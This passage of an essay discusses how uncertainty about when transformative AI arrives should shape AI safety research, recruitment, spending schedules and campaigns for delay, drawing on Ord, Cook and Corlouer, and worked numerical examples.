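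A wide range of possible arrival dates also makes slow projects more attractive than they first appear. Ord gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long another book of his would take to have an effect. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, though he had thought it was too late to write one. He guesses that if someone's best option ignoring AI would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time once she took AI into account.

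His examples of slow projects that succeeded include *The Precipice*, the field of AI governance, and Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations. Giving What We Can now has more than 10,000 members. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but in each case there turned out to be enough time.

Ord accepts that safety work for early dates is more neglected and easier to make concrete, and he thinks governments still do too little of it. But he objects to telling everyone to do only that. He would rather have people specialise in different dates, so that the community covers the range.

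One researcher replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought that work aimed at short timelines would carry over fairly well to long ones, but that work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon.

If advanced AI arrives late, the skills safety researchers build now will probably stay useful for longer than their findings. Someone who spends two years learning to monitor today's AI will still be a skilled researcher in 2045, but her findings may be out of date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that only 1–30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if advanced AI came in 2050.

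Long-term research may also be worth more on short timelines than the reply implies. The online essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can leave an unfinished theory for automated researchers to complete, and that even a partial theory would help direct them. Critics in the discussion pointed out that someone with enough computing power would have to choose to pursue it. One thought short timelines still cut the value of such research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from work on systems that companies are about to release. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested succeeded on problems with clear scores, which unfinished theories rarely have.

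### Research now or more researchers later

People face the same choice about how to use their time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that direct research is usually more valuable when done later, because people understand a danger better as it gets closer. Someone who starts decades early may study the wrong danger, or spend years on something that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

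Ord thought three other kinds of work were better done early. Correcting a movement that is heading in the wrong direction achieves more if done soon. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. The effects of recruitment can compound, and Ord thought one early hour spent on it could easily produce a hundred hours of later work.

He made an exception for research with many steps that each depend on the one before. Adding staff at the end can't make up for starting such work late, though he was unsure how early it needed to begin. He later cited Cotton-Barratt's argument as another reason to do some direct research early.

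When Ord wrote, a survey of experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040. He recommended a decade of growth and preparation before shifting the emphasis to direct research. That decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts are now earlier than they were when he wrote. Even on his original schedule, direct research should now take a larger share of the effort.

### How quickly to spend the money

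A donor can also invest her money and spend it later. Cook and Corlouer built a model to find the best schedule for a single fund that represents all donors to AI safety. Each year the fund divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. The fund wants to maximise

U = the sum over all years t of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt),

where p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it does, and d is a discount for other disasters that would make the work useless. The model calculates Q from the research and influence that the fund has built up by then.

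Several features of the model discourage a last-minute rush. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more progress, so spreading the work out is cheaper. But influence loses half its value in under three years and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so progress adds little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is likely.

The table gives the best average spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the fund each year. In the easy, medium and hard cases, AI that arrived in 2022 would have had a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of going well. (Cook and Corlouer describe two of the hard cases with slightly different figures, so the table gives ranges.)

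| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, donors were spending at most about 3%. The S-shaped curve probably explains why greater difficulty calls for faster spending in the first column and slower spending in the others. If AI is close, the fund has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all, but if AI is decades away, it can save until it has enough money to get there.

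It can make sense to ignore the most likely arrival dates altogether. In the model, when the chance of success is tiny at first but would rise steeply after some decades of work, it is sometimes best to save for a late arrival even if AI will probably come by 2030. In other cases it is best to spend heavily now even if the median arrival date is 2050, because influence will soon be too expensive or too short-lived to be worth buying.

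In the medium case with a median arrival date of 2030, the best spending schedule makes the chance of success about 39% higher, in relative terms, than steady spending of 4% a year. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain is less than 2%. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year.

The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has around 40 adjustable inputs, some of which Cook chose after about five minutes' thought. It also leaves out most safety research funded by others, which Cook and a co-author expect to be its biggest weakness. One commenter thought the model's 2% discount for other disasters was far too high. That discount is over 20 times the yearly existential risk based on Ord's estimates, although it also covers lesser disasters that would ruin the work. A lower discount would favour slower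 spending.

A second version of the model puts the greatest effort after the most likely arrival date. The same commenter found this absurd, but it is less strange than it seems because most of the probability can fall after that date. In one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, 2028 is the most likely year, yet he gives only a 27% chance that AI arrives by then.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and finds that much slower spending is best, never more than 5% a year, even if AI is likely to come soon. One reason may be that the model counts money left over after AI arrives as useful, while Cook and Corlouer give it no value. The paper's author doesn't trust the model much either.

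Saved money can also be lost. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after they published. Their main calculation assumed that unspent money would keep growing, but a fund that might lose half its value has more reason to spend early.

### A portfolio with three dates

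Suppose a group can either do 100 researcher-years of work itself or put the same effort into training newcomers, who would add 25 researcher-years by 2028, 150 by 2035 or 300 by 2045. Suppose also that AI will arrive in one of those three years, and that each doubling of the total research done by then lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. The values of a safe outcome roughly follow Forethought's, and all the other figures are invented.

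| Arrival | Probability | Researcher-years by others | Value of a safe outcome | Return on research for that date | Return on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| 2035 | 45% | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 30% | 40,000 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

Each return is the percentage points of risk removed, multiplied by the probability of the arrival date and the value of a safe outcome. For 2028, the group adds 5% to the existing research. This removes 0.35 percentage points of risk, which is multiplied by a quarter to give a return of 0.088. For 2035, the group adds only 1%.

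The most probable date is 2035, but research aimed at 2028 has almost twice the expected return of research aimed at 2035. Most of the return from training newcomers comes from the 2035 case. Because they can work whichever date is right, their returns for all three dates should be added together, which gives 0.104, slightly more than the 0.088 from research aimed at 2028. But if half of that research would still be useful in 2035, its return rises to 0.111, which is more than the return from training.

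The return on research for 2028 falls as other groups work on it too, and once they have added nearly 2,000 researcher-years, research for 2035 is equally good. This is why Ord advises groups to specialise based on what everyone else is doing as well as on the probabilities.

Beliefs about how likely catastrophe is can also change which arrival date safety work should plan for. If the problem is so hard that doubling research would lower the 2028 risk by only two percentage points, the return on research for that date drops to 0.035, and 2035 becomes the better target.

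### Preparing for a late date and causing one

A portfolio prepares for arrival dates that the group can't control. Training people for 2045 does nothing to stop AI arriving in 2028, and changing the odds of that requires work on delay itself. If someone plans as though AI will certainly arrive late because she believes only a late arrival is survivable, her plan fails if AI comes early.

Delay works by moving probability from one date to another. Suppose, with more invented figures, that the chance of a safe outcome is 40% in 2028 and 60% in 2035. A campaign that moves one percentage point of probability from 2028 to 2035 is worth 0.44 in the table's units, five times the return on the group's research for 2028. (How much such a campaign would cost is a separate question.)

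That calculation values a safe outcome in 2035 at 1.4, which assumes that AI arrived late without a deliberate delay. Forethought's medium scenario looks better partly because takeoff is slower, and a deliberate delay may not slow takeoff. China's influence could still grow during the delay, especially if China didn't take part. If a safe outcome in 2035 were worth no more than one in 2028, the campaign's value would fall to 0.2, still more than twice that of the research.

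Cook and Corlouer assume that donors can't affect the arrival date. They expected this assumption to make little difference if AI was close, because they thought donors could do almost nothing to delay it. That was fair in 2022, but it is weaker now that the heads of several leading companies have called for a slowdown. One reader of Ord's argument thinks the safety field as a whole makes the same mistake, putting too much effort into alignment and too little into gaining time. He argues that if alignment is unlikely to succeed on a short timeline, that is a reason to lengthen the timeline.

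Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but he also wants people to prepare for AI that arrives next year. He told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause because development would restart only if society found a compelling case for it, whereas a pause suggests that work resumes automatically. Someone who campaigns for a moratorium still needs colleagues preparing for AI that could arrive in 2028, in case the campaign fails. If it succeeds, slow projects such as training researchers become more valuable, and it helps to have started them already.
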